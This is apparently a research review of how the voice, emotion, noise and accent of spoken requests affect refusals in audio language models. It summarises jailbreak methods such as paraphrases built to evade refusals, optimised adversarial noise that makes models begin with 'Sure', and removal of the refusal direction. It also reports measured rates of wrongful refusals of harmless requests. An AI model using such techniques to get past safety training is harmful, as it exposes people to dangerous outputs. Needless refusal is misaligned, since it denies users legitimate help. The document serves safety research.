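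*Audio Jailbreak* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o behave similarly on text and plain speech. This doesn't show whether their refusal training included spoken examples, because refusals learned from text could carry over to speech. Similar behaviour also doesn't mean that a model reliably refuses harmful requests, since LLaMA-Omni refused almost nothing when Foo and Lee tried it.

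Neither version predicts whether an unfamiliar voice will make a model refuse more or less often. Training shapes behaviour on inputs that resemble the examples, and on other inputs refusals might change in either direction. This would fit both the edits that made Qwen2-Audio refuse more often and a result in *AOR-Bench*, where switching from a male to a female voice cut MiMo-V2-Omni's refusals of harmless requests from 48.1% to 41.7%. But an explanation that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute by testing finished models. The better test is to change the training data and see how refusals change.

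### What developers disclose

The most specific account is an old one, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It attributes the model's refusals of spoken requests mainly to its training on text, which "successfully carried over to audio". When OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, the model avoided unsafe responses 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio. It avoided wrongful refusals 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio.

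However, OpenAI used a diverse set of input voices in GPT-4o's post-training so that the model would behave the same way for different users. It also trained the model to refuse some requests that only arise with audio, such as identifying a person by their voice. The rate of correct refusals for voice identification rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

OpenAI then compared GPT-4o's safety behaviour on 3 of its own preset voices and 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, and found no difference. All the test speech was synthesised, and OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, emotional tone, background noise and people talking over each other. The card also mentions anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, noise and echoes made the model less safe. Narrow training data would produce this pattern of steady refusals across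 the kinds of voice used in training and weaker refusals for other audio. But OpenAI gives no figures for the drops in safety, and misheard words could have caused some of them.

Alibaba's reports are less specific. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* covers the post-training of the Thinker, the part that writes the answers, in two sentences. They list conversations in text, images, audio and mixtures of these, and don't mention safety. The report describes preference training only for the Talker, where the preferred output was speech with fewer mispronounced words and misplaced pauses.

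The Qwen Team trained the Thinker in its next model, Qwen3-Omni, to match the output probabilities of larger Qwen3 text models, and used Qwen3 to grade some of the Thinker's answers (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). A model trained this way could pick up its teachers' refusals, but the report's account of post-training doesn't say whether the prompts included harmful requests.

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a more direct way to carry a model's behavior over from text to speech. The developers found that the model answered typed queries better than spoken ones, so for queries they had in both forms, they generated an answer to the typed version and trained the model to give that answer to the spoken version. If some of those queries were harmful and the model refused the typed versions, it would have learned to refuse the spoken versions too, without anyone building a spoken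 safety dataset. The report doesn't say whether this happened or how varied the voices were.

Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio probably did learn from refusals of spoken requests. The Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) lists ten collections of written conversations whose user messages the developers converted to speech in a variety of voices. One is the training set from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models. About 12% of the prompts in that set, 110,983 out of 939,344, concern safety or other requests a model should refuse. The Kimi Team used 900,000 samples from the set, so if the proportion held, roughly 100,000 of the spoken requests came from the safety portion, though some of these may have been harmless requests included for contrast. The developers also filtered out text that was hard to speak and don't say how much of the safety material was left.

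Even so, the variety the Kimi Team describes is in the speakers' voices. For a separate set of spoken conversations, it used more than 125,000 timbres, the qualities that distinguish one person's voice from another's. The report also lists about 51 hours of emotional speech from five datasets, but the developers used those recordings to teach the model to name the emotion. A model trained this way could become good at recognising anger with little or no practice at refusing an angry speaker, which would be an example of mismatched generalisation.

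Adding variety isn't technically difficult. *FLM-Audio* (2025) describes a set of 200,000 synthetic dialogues for training a model in ordinary conversation. Its developers drew on more than 700 human voices, used two different user voices for each transcript, and mixed in background noise and other people's speech. Developers could apply the same method to refusals, and some may already do so without reporting it.

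### Synthetic tests and synthetic training

Most safety tests of audio models use synthetic speech, but the speech chosen for a test is not evidence of what the models' developers used in training. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* used the same synthesiser settings and normalised loudness throughout, to keep the voice from influencing the results. *VoxSafeBench* also used a synthesiser, but included a set of recordings with seven groups of English accents, three age groups and different emotions and backgrounds.

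If a model learned its refusals from clean synthetic voices, a test with similar voices would make it look safer than it is for real users. The most useful check would be to compare calm human and calm synthetic recordings of the same requests, because the two versions of the data explanation predict different results. Qian and Li's pilot with human speakers doesn't allow this comparison because it reported no neutral recordings.

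### What happens when researchers add spoken refusals

Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio to reason before answering. Their training set had 1,000 harmful questions with safe reasoning and answers, and 2,000 harmless examples from a set of school mathematics problems and a set of general instructions. They converted the questions to speech with OpenAI's synthesiser. Ordinary training minimised

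$$\alpha f(\mathbf{w};\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})+(1-\alpha)f(\mathbf{w};\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}})$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the model's weights, $f$ for the error on each set of examples, and $\alpha$ (here 0.5) for the weight given to safety.

They then tested the model on plain harmful requests, on paraphrases designed to get past refusals, and on plain requests followed by three seconds of noise. An attacker with access to the model's weights computes this noise to make the answer begin with "Sure". The table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model judged harmful.

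| Training | Plain requests | Paraphrased requests | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 68.6 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0 | 50.6 | 26.3 |
| *Rebellion* training | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training removed every failure on plain requests, but half of the paraphrased ones still got harmful answers. When the noise lasted six seconds instead of three, the failure rate of the model with ordinary training rose from 26% to 85%. Its refusals had therefore generalised poorly beyond requests like those in the training set. They may well generalise poorly to new voices too, but the experiment doesn't show this. The paraphrases changed the words, so they don't test the same text spoken differently, and noise optimised against a particular model is very different from fear in a speaker's voice.

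Huang and colleagues also looked for representation drift, which they define as the straight-line distance between a model's activations for the original request and for the altered one. They plotted the activations at the last token and found that computed noise shifted them slightly. The model never predicted "Sure" as the next word before the shift, but did so for at least 74% of requests afterwards. They conjecture that the drift causes the failure. The evidence is weak, because the attacker chose the noise to produce that word, and distance alone doesn't show whether the activations moved against the refusal direction.

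Their remedy was to train the model to refuse even when its activations shift in the most damaging way:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\rVert\le\rho}\ \alpha f_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}(\mathbf{w};\mathcal{D}_{\text{safety}})+(1-\alpha)f(\mathbf{w};\mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}})$$

At each step, the method estimates the shift $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, no larger than $\rho$, that would most increase the error on the safety examples. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that shift. Harmful answers to paraphrased requests fell from 50.6% to zero with no new training examples. Refusals can therefore generalise without more varied data, and a failure to generalise may be due as much to the training method as to the data.

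The side effects of this remedy are unclear. Huang and colleagues checked that the model could still answer mathematics and biology questions, but they didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refused far too many of those requests might still pass the checks.

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful refusals. They had GPT-4 Turbo change one to three words in each of 700 harmful questions to make a harmless counterpart. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend cats. Google's speech synthesiser read the questions in randomly chosen American English voices. The researchers kept the speech encoder fixed and trained only the backbone.

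Their method resembles the refusal direction. They first averaged the difference between a model's final activations on harmful questions that it refuses and on the harmless partners:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\tilde{V}(d_n^{h})-V(d_n^{b})\right)$$

Here $d_n^{h}$ is a harmful question, $d_n^{b}$ is its harmless partner, and $V$ is the activation that determines the first word of the answer. The tilde marks activations recorded when the model was given a written instruction to refuse. The researchers kept the components of $\Delta$ that most favour "I", the usual first word of a refusal. They then trained the model to shift its activations by that amount for harmful questions and by the opposite amount for harmless ones.

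They compared this with more conventional fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful when questions were asked only in speech, and the percentage of harmless questions that the model refused.

| Training | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio: wrongful refusals | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-Omni: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
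| Complete safe answers | 19.8 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| First word only, unrelated harmless questions | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| First word only, near-identical harmless questions | 1.3 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Reshaped activations | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Training on complete answers made both models less safe, even though the data included spoken harmful questions with safe replies. That training used a different set of 1,400 examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, the result shows that including spoken safety examples doesn't guarantee reliable refusals.

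The two middle rows better isolate the effect of the training data, since the harmful questions and the training method were the same in both. Replacing unrelated harmless questions with ones nearly identical to the harmful questions cut Qwen2-Audio's wrongful refusals from 16.6% to 10.1%, while harmful answers rose by less than half a percentage point. Variety in the harmless examples affects what a model learns to refuse, and the same could be true of voices. If the training data included panicked speech only in harmful requests, a model might learn to refuse anyone who sounds panicked.

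The results for typed questions are evidence against the explanation that refusal training simply lacked spoken examples. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 13.1% of typed questions and 8.6% of spoken ones. The extra training, which reshaped the model's activations using spoken questions and short written instructions, reduced the typed figure to 2.7%. The model's refusals had been weak for both typed and spoken questions, and the training strengthened both.

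This kind of weakness could come from refusals lost earlier, when the model was trained on audio. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) found that Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model used as the backbone, gave harmful answers less than 8% of the time, while Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio gave them significantly more often. It concludes that audio training had diluted the backbone's safety. Even fine-tuning on harmless audio can weaken a model's safety. Yang and colleagues reproduce figures for Qwen2-Audio which suggest that speech itself wasn't the main problem. The model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of questions asked in speech alone, 10.9% of those asked in text, and 28.1% when a written instruction accompanied the speech.

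Yang and colleagues tested only plain questions, so their results don't show whether the new refusals would still work if the voice changed. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same requests and refusals, one with a single neutral voice and the other with many accents, emotions and speeds. They would then test both copies on a delivery absent from the training data, such as whispering, and include harmless requests in the same voice. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. OpenAI's use of diverse voices for GPT-4o comes closest, but the system card gives no results for a version trained without them.

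### Why does Qwen2.5-Omni hold up?

Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 99% of requests in every emotion in the emotion test, although its developers disclose no spoken refusal data. This seems to contradict the data explanation, but the refusal rate may be high partly because the AdvBench requests are blunt. The same model gave harmful answers to 8.6% of the questions that Yang and colleagues used, even in plain speech. An emotional voice might have more effect on those questions, because more of them should be close to the threshold for refusal.

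If the stability is real, broader training data could explain it, but too little has been disclosed about the data to confirm or rule that out. A stronger backbone could also explain it, but Kimi-Audio makes that less convincing. Its developers also started from Qwen2.5, yet *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, before any fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62% of AdvBench requests in synthetic speech, compared with 0.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

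The same comparison fits the data explanation poorly, because there is better evidence that Kimi-Audio's training data included spoken refusals in many voices. But its developers further pretrained its backbone on 585 billion audio tokens and as many text tokens, which may have weakened any refusals the backbone started with.

The remaining possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Omni processes speech more like text. Its developers converted several written tests to speech and compared the results with those of Qwen2-7B, a text model that read the questions. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B scored 82%, Qwen2-Audio 18% and Qwen2.5-Omni 85%. On a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 69%, 33% and 66%. Qwen2.5-Omni roughly matched the text model, while Qwen2-Audio scored far lower, so refusals learned from text might carry over to speech more fully in Qwen2.5-Omni.

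But models that perform well on spoken tasks don't consistently have stable refusals. The next table shows the non-refusal rates from the emotion test beside scores from the Qwen2.5-Omni report for spoken science questions and for refusals of AdvBench requests in plain speech.

| Model | Spoken science questions correct (%) | Plain spoken requests refused (%) | Non-refusal, neutral voice (%) | Non-refusal, highest emotion (%) |
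|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.5 | 96.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| MiniCPM-o | 78.0 | 97.7 | 5.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.1 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

MiniCPM-o answers spoken questions nearly as well as Qwen2.5-Omni, yet an angry voice defeated many of its refusals. Qwen2-Audio is much worse at spoken questions, but emotion barely affected its refusals in this test (Qian and Li's results for it differ). All three models refused nearly every plain request, so a high refusal rate on plain speech is a poor guide to how a model will respond to an angry voice. Task scores may be too coarse to show this weakness, since a model can answer questions correctly while its encoder passes on an angry voice in a form that weakens refusal.

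## Does acoustic change distort what the speech encoder passes on?

In every model researchers have examined, changing how a request is spoken alters the speech encoder's output, even when the words remain recoverable. This representation drift occurs both in models whose refusals hold and in models whose refusals fail, so its presence alone can't explain the failures. An explanation also has to cover the direction of the drift and what the later layers do with it.

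### Why an encoder keeps the voice as well as the words

Speech recognisers are trained to produce the right transcript. This training doesn't penalise the encoder for also carrying information about the speaker or the room, as long as the part of the network that writes the transcript can ignore it. Some of that information may even help. A hiss could come from an "s" or a kettle, and an encoder that represents the kettle can tell them apart more easily.

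Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found evidence that Whisper, the recogniser from which Qwen2-Audio's encoder descends, encodes background sounds as well as speech. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied recordings with transcripts but no labels for background sounds. Gong and colleagues froze the model, played it 50 kinds of everyday sound, and trained a linear classifier on each layer to name the sound. In the other recognisers they tested, the classifiers did worse on deeper layers, but Whisper's deepest layers still held the information. Whisper also tended to transcribe speech most reliably over the kinds of noise that its encoder represented most clearly. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and uses it to recognise the words, rather than filtering the noise out. Their evidence that Whisper uses the noise type in this way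 is only this correlation.

Properties of the voice also survive encoding. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on a later version of Whisper's encoder. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. They tested each probe on a speaker who was not in its training data.

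| Property | Options | Encoder layer (of 32) | Probe accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background sound | 50 | last | 87.0% | Gong and colleagues |
| Accent | 4 | 22 | 97.0% | Glazer and colleagues |
| Speaker's sex | 2 | 25 | 94.6% | Glazer and colleagues |
| Clean or difficult recording | 2 | 27 | 90.0% | Glazer and colleagues |
| Speaking style | 7 | 24 | 83.5% | Koduru and colleagues |

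The speaking-style result is the most relevant to refusals because only that test kept the words fixed. The accent groups had different speakers, as did the clean and difficult recordings, so those probes may partly reflect other differences between the recordings.

The encoder can preserve the words alongside this other information if it represents them along different directions from the voice. Suppose one number in a vector tracks the speech sound and another tracks the speaker. A new voice changes only the second number, so a component that uses only the first gives the same result.

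Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that six encoders, including WavLM and HuBERT, represent differences between speakers and differences between speech sounds along nearly perpendicular directions. They averaged each encoder's output for each of 39 speech sounds and each of 40 speakers, and found the main directions along which each set of averages varied. They then removed the speaker directions and measured how much of the variation among speech sounds remained. The layers where the two sets of directions were closest to perpendicular tended to identify speech sounds most accurately. These encoders learned from unlabelled speech, so the result may not hold for Whisper.

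Under this arrangement, a recording could pass a word error rate check even if its voice changed much of what the backbone receives, so an accurate transcript is not evidence that the encoder's output stayed the same.

Encoders differ in which layers hold most information about the voice. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) finds most speaker characteristics in the first ten layers of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and weaker traces in later layers. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) finds speaker information in the early layers of the large version of WavLM and again in layers 21 to 23.

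### How far a change of delivery moves the encoder's output

A probe shows that a difference exists but not how large it is. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, measured the size directly. They averaged an encoder's output over each recording and compared recordings by cosine distance:

$$d(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}')=1-\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}'}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}'\rVert}$$

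The distance is 0 when the two averages point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. To give these distances a natural scale, Kovalev and Manocha used recordings of actors who repeated the same sentences in several emotions. In seven encoders, including two versions of Whisper, the largest average distance between two deliveries was 6.5 to 8.2 times the smallest average distance between repeated takes of one delivery. Strongly fearful speech was always one of the two deliveries furthest apart.

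By this measure a frightened voice is a large disturbance, but the size of a disturbance only partly predicts the damage it does. Kovalev and Manocha added sounds such as church bells and breaking glass to recordings and tested transcription, speaker verification, emotion recognition and the recognition of spoken commands. When a sound ran through the whole recording, sounds that caused more drift also tended to do more damage, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 (1 would mean an identical ordering). This pattern did not hold when the sounds played only in the pauses between words. At a moderate volume, near-continuous sounds caused more drift in the pauses than when they overlapped the speech, but they raised the word error rate by only 0.5 percentage points in the pauses, compared with 5.6 when they overlapped the speech.

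*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports a similar mismatch involving safety. Café noise and traffic noise shifted Kimi-Audio's acoustic embeddings by nearly the same cosine distance, 0.12 and 0.14. After fine-tuning on harmless spoken questions with café noise added, the model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of AdvBench requests. After fine-tuning with traffic noise instead, it gave harmful answers to 18.5%. The noise was in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a noisy request.

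Accent is among the easiest properties to read from Whisper's encoder, yet it has little average effect on refusals. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests spoken by synthesisers. The average rate of harmful answers was 22.1% for the default American voice and between 22.1% and 24.5% for British, Indian and Australian accents. Some individual models changed more, in both directions. A British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% but raised the rate for Meta's Spirit LM from 27.2% to 39.8%.

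Peng and colleagues also had six people record some of the requests, and the average rate for these recordings was 21.5%. This result counts against the idea that the models learned to refuse mainly in clean synthetic voices, which would make ordinary human recordings more dangerous than synthetic ones. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the training data lacked emotional voices.

Some measures of similarity miss drift altogether. Koduru and colleagues compared speaking styles with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two sets of activations have the same internal arrangement. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for the same sentences in two styles, one sentence per row, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

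$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the sentences lie in the same pattern relative to one another. In Whisper, every pair of styles scored between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer, although a probe could identify the style from the same activations.

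Both results can hold because CKA subtracts the averages. If whispering moved every sentence's activations by the same vector, the subtraction would remove the shift and CKA would equal 1, but a probe could still identify whispered speech perfectly. The Whisper model's results look roughly like this. A probe also works on a new speaker only if the styles differ in a similar way across speakers. Drift caused by speaking style therefore seems at least partly systematic, with each style pushing activations in its own consistent direction.

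### What the later layers do with the drift

Cheng and colleagues used t-SNE to plot activations from three of the models in their benchmark: the robust Qwen2-Audio, the moderately affected MiniCPM-o and the fragile SALMONN 7B. t-SNE turns high-dimensional data into a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

Cheng and colleagues report that at the encoder's output, recordings in all three models clustered mainly by type of edit, so different requests with the same background noise or change of pitch were grouped together. The models then differed inside the backbone. In Qwen2-Audio, recordings clustered by meaning from about layer 8, and by layer 31 the edited versions mostly overlapped the originals. MiniCPM-o began shifting to clusters based on meaning earlier but never completed the shift, and its recordings were still scattered at layer 27. In SALMONN 7B, the clusters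 for different edits stayed separate through layer 31.

If encoder outputs vary with the sound in both robust and fragile models, how the backbone handles that variation may matter more than how much there is. Cheng and colleagues go further, saying that SALMONN's persistent clusters explain its weakness. A comparison of three models can't establish that, especially since the models also differ in their backbones, projectors and training. Causation could also run the other way. Activations near the last layer largely determine the model's next words, so SALMONN's late clusters may partly reflect the different replies it was about to give.

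t-SNE can draw a wide gap between clusters whose activations differ little, or shrink a large difference, so the change in the maps at layer 8 doesn't show that drift fell below a particular level there. Cheng and colleagues got similar maps with a second method, UMAP, but it also distorts distances.

Koduru and colleagues' probes show why merged clusters can mislead. The probes identified the speaking style with a peak accuracy of 82% in Qwen2-Audio's encoder, 79% after the projector, and 78% to 80% in every layer of the backbone. The projector linearly maps each vector of 1,280 numbers to one of 4,096, which can change the distances between vectors without losing information. The similarity between styles, as measured by CKA, also fell sharply in the backbone. Koduru and colleagues tested natural changes of style, not Cheng and colleagues' edits, so the two sets of results don't directly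 contradict each other. But the backbone clearly still held information about speaking style in the layers where Cheng and colleagues' maps show the edits merging.

Later layers can also keep one property of a voice and lose another. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which examines a model with no separate speech encoder, a probe's accuracy at identifying individual speakers fell from 99.7% at layer 6 to almost chance by layer 48. The speaker's sex could still be identified nearly perfectly at the last layer. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) attributes the pattern of voice information in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to training that emphasises content and suppresses cues about the speaker.

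A model can keep information about delivery without weakening its refusals. In Koduru and colleagues' test, probes could still identify the style with 74% accuracy at Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer. The model could also use some of that information, naming the tone correctly for 54% of recordings, compared with 20% for Qwen2-Audio and 14% by chance. Yet emotion barely changed Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of openly harmful requests.

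The evidence on Qwen2-Audio's refusal direction fits less well with the idea that the backbone cancels drift. Qian and Li measured projections onto that direction at layer 14, by which recordings in Cheng and colleagues' maps already clustered by meaning. Fast speech projected to −0.18 and a commanding voice to −0.24, both well below neutral speech, as was panic. A flat map could easily fail to show this kind of difference, because one direction among thousands contributes little to the overall distances between activations. However, the projections don't match the failures exactly, since fast speech got slightly more harmful answers than the commanding voice despite its higher projection. Qian and Li call the analysis exploratory.

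Peng and colleagues also used t-SNE, but to compare kinds of request rather than kinds of delivery. They plotted last-layer representations of harmless requests, harmful ones, and harmful ones reworded to be persuasive. In LLaMA-Omni, the typed requests formed separate groups by kind, while the spoken ones fell into one cluster. The model gave harmful answers to 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken requests stayed separated by kind, and the rates were almost equal, at 6.9% for text and 7.3% for speech. GLM-4-Voice, which converts speech into discrete tokens before processing it, had overlapping clusters for speech and text and similar rates for both.

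LLaMA-Omni's problem therefore seems different from SALMONN's, where the activations separate the edits too persistently. LLaMA-Omni's activations don't separate harmful speech from harmless speech enough. But a model that answers nearly every spoken request would probably have similar final activations for harmful and harmless ones, so the single cluster could be a result of the missing refusals. Peng and colleagues credit GLM-4-Voice's stability to its discrete tokens, although two other models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, had large gaps between text and speech.

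### Why a large shift need not weaken refusal

Only the part of a shift that lies along the refusal direction changes the projection, as in the stop-sign example. If a change of delivery causes a shift $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ at some layer, the projection changes by $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Kovalev and Manocha make the same argument for any task that depends on a weighted sum of an encoder's outputs.

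That part is tiny if the drift points in a random direction. Take a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The refusal direction can serve as one of the axes, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2\big]=\frac{1}{d},\qquad \text{typical size}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

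Activations in Qwen2-Audio's backbone have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift typically has $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ of its length along the refusal direction. About 95% of random shifts have less than 1/32 of their length along it.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the calm stop-sign question projected to 6.0 and the threshold for refusal was 3.9. A shift directly opposite the refusal direction would need to be 2.1 units long to reach the threshold. A typical random shift in 4,096 dimensions would need to be 64 times as long, about 134 units, and half of all random shifts would strengthen the refusal instead. Random shifts could still push requests that start very close to the threshold below it, but they shouldn't lower the average projection the way panic did in Qian and Li's measurements.

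Foo and Lee's experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni support the assumption that most directions hardly matter for refusal. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the refusal margin by 7.10, while removing random directions changed it by no more than 0.02 at any point they tested.

The figure of 1/64 applies if drift is equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Mohamed and colleagues measured this with a score that is roughly the proportion of dimensions used evenly, and got values from near 0 to 0.18 across their encoders. If a backbone used 18% of 4,096 dimensions, or about 740, and the refusal direction was among them, the typical share of drift along that direction would rise to about 1/27. With only 100 dimensions in use, it would be 1/10. If the refusal direction was outside the dimensions in use, the share would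 be close to zero.

Drift can have a much larger effect if it is systematic. For a given delivery, the drift on each request splits into an average shift $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, common to all requests, and a remainder $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ that differs between them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}=\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The remainder averages to zero over many requests, so a fall in the average projection must come from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The probes suggest that each speaking style has a consistent average shift, but they don't show whether that shift points against refusal. Qian and Li's projections suggest that the shift for panic in Qwen2-Audio does. Computed noise, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, is an extreme case of a systematic shift, because an attacker chooses it for its effect on the answer. Nobody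 chooses a frightened voice that way, so if its average shift points against refusal, something in the model's training must have linked frightened voices to that direction.

Drift could also weaken refusal indirectly, because most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. A shift at right angles to the refusal direction can lengthen the activation without changing its projection, and rescaling then shrinks the projection. In the earlier example, background noise left the projection at 6.0 but increased the activation's length from 6.0 to 6.9, so rescaling would make the projection 13% smaller. If a shift is also at right angles to the original activation, the loss equals the cosine distance, so a distance of 0.12 means a 12% loss. A loss of that size would defeat only refusals that were already weak, but it could occur without any link between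 the sound and the refusal direction.

Later layers can also turn a shift towards the refusal direction. A small shift $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ at the encoder's output becomes roughly $J\boldsymbol{\delta}$ at a later layer, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive that layer is to each of the encoder's outputs. Its effect on refusal is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot(J\boldsymbol{\delta})=(J^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

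The direction that matters at the encoder is $J^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which may not resemble the difference between harmful and harmless speech. When Foo and Lee removed a harmful-versus-harmless direction inside the encoder, the refusal margin stayed the same. However, only 2% to 3% of what they removed would otherwise have survived the encoder's final steps, so the test couldn't have detected much. A better test would compare calm and panicked recordings of the same requests, remove the average difference between them at the encoder's output, and check whether the refusals return.

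## Is refusal more weakly connected to speech than to text?

Speech may be more weakly connected than text to a model's refusal mechanism. This could leave spoken requests close enough to the threshold for refusal that a change in delivery affects whether the model refuses. But a weak connection can't by itself explain why a model answers a request in a panicked voice and refuses it in a calm one, because both are speech.

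In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful request projected to 6.4 on the refusal direction and the average harmless one to 1.4, and the model refused anything above 3.9. Suppose those figures describe typed requests. Speech could bring harmful requests closer to the threshold by lowering every projection equally, or by narrowing the gap between harmful and harmless requests. The last column shows the result of lowering the projection by another 2.4, as panic did in that example.

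| How the backbone processes speech | Average harmful request | Average harmless request | Harmful request after a fall of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly like text | 6.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 (refusal) |
| Every projection 1.5 lower | 4.9 | −0.1 | 2.5 (answer) |
| Gap narrowed to 40% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 (answer) |

An equal fall would also reduce wrongful refusals, whereas a narrower gap would bring harmless requests closer to being refused.

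Two studies seem to disagree about how strongly refusal is connected to speech. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction computed from text works almost perfectly on speech. Lin and colleagues concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for steering a model towards refusal.

### Removing the refusal direction

Foo and Lee built 588 pairs of requests covering 14 kinds of harm. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, and used templates to generate a harmless request on the same subject as each one. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. One synthetic voice read all the requests. At each layer they tested, Foo and Lee computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations, then removed it while the model processed requests about four kinds of harm they had left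 out of the calculation.

They measured the refusal margin instead of scoring whole answers. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model begins its response to $x$ with token $t$. Let $R$ be a set of refusal openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and $C$ a set of compliant ones such as "Sure" and "Here". The margin is

$$G(x)=\log\frac{\sum_{r\in R}p_r(x)}{\sum_{c\in C}p_c(x)}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful speech was 6.85, which makes a refusal opener $e^{6.85}$, or about 940, times as likely as a compliant one.

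| Removed from Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| Sixteen directions at the projector | −0.14 |
| Direction at layer 8 (of 28) | −0.10 |
| Direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Direction at layer 16, computed with naturally worded harmless prompts | −1.79 |

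Removing the layer 16 direction lowered the average margin to −0.25, making the two kinds of opener almost equally likely. When Foo and Lee restored each request's original projection, 95% of the lost margin returned. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24, while random directions had almost no effect. In the other four models too, the largest effects came from the middle or later layers of the backbone.

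The effect at the projector was tiny, but blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings, which suggests that refusal does depend on the audio. Foo and Lee computed the projector direction from each recording's average over time, which discards the order of the sounds. Words depend on that order, so information about harm could pass through the projector without showing up in the average.

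### A text direction works on speech

Foo and Lee also gave the backbone the same requests as text and computed a second direction from them at layer 16. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76. If the margin for speech depended only on the component along the speech direction, removing another direction with cosine $c$ to it would remove only about $c^2$ of the effect, or 58% for $c=0.76$. Both measured figures are higher, so the two directions probably share most of what affects refusal and differ mainly in ways that affect it less.

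Shared wording can't fully explain the transfer either. Foo and Lee reworded 47 of the requests, keeping the intent but few of the words, and removed a direction computed from the other 541 pairs. The effect was 75% as large as with the original wording.

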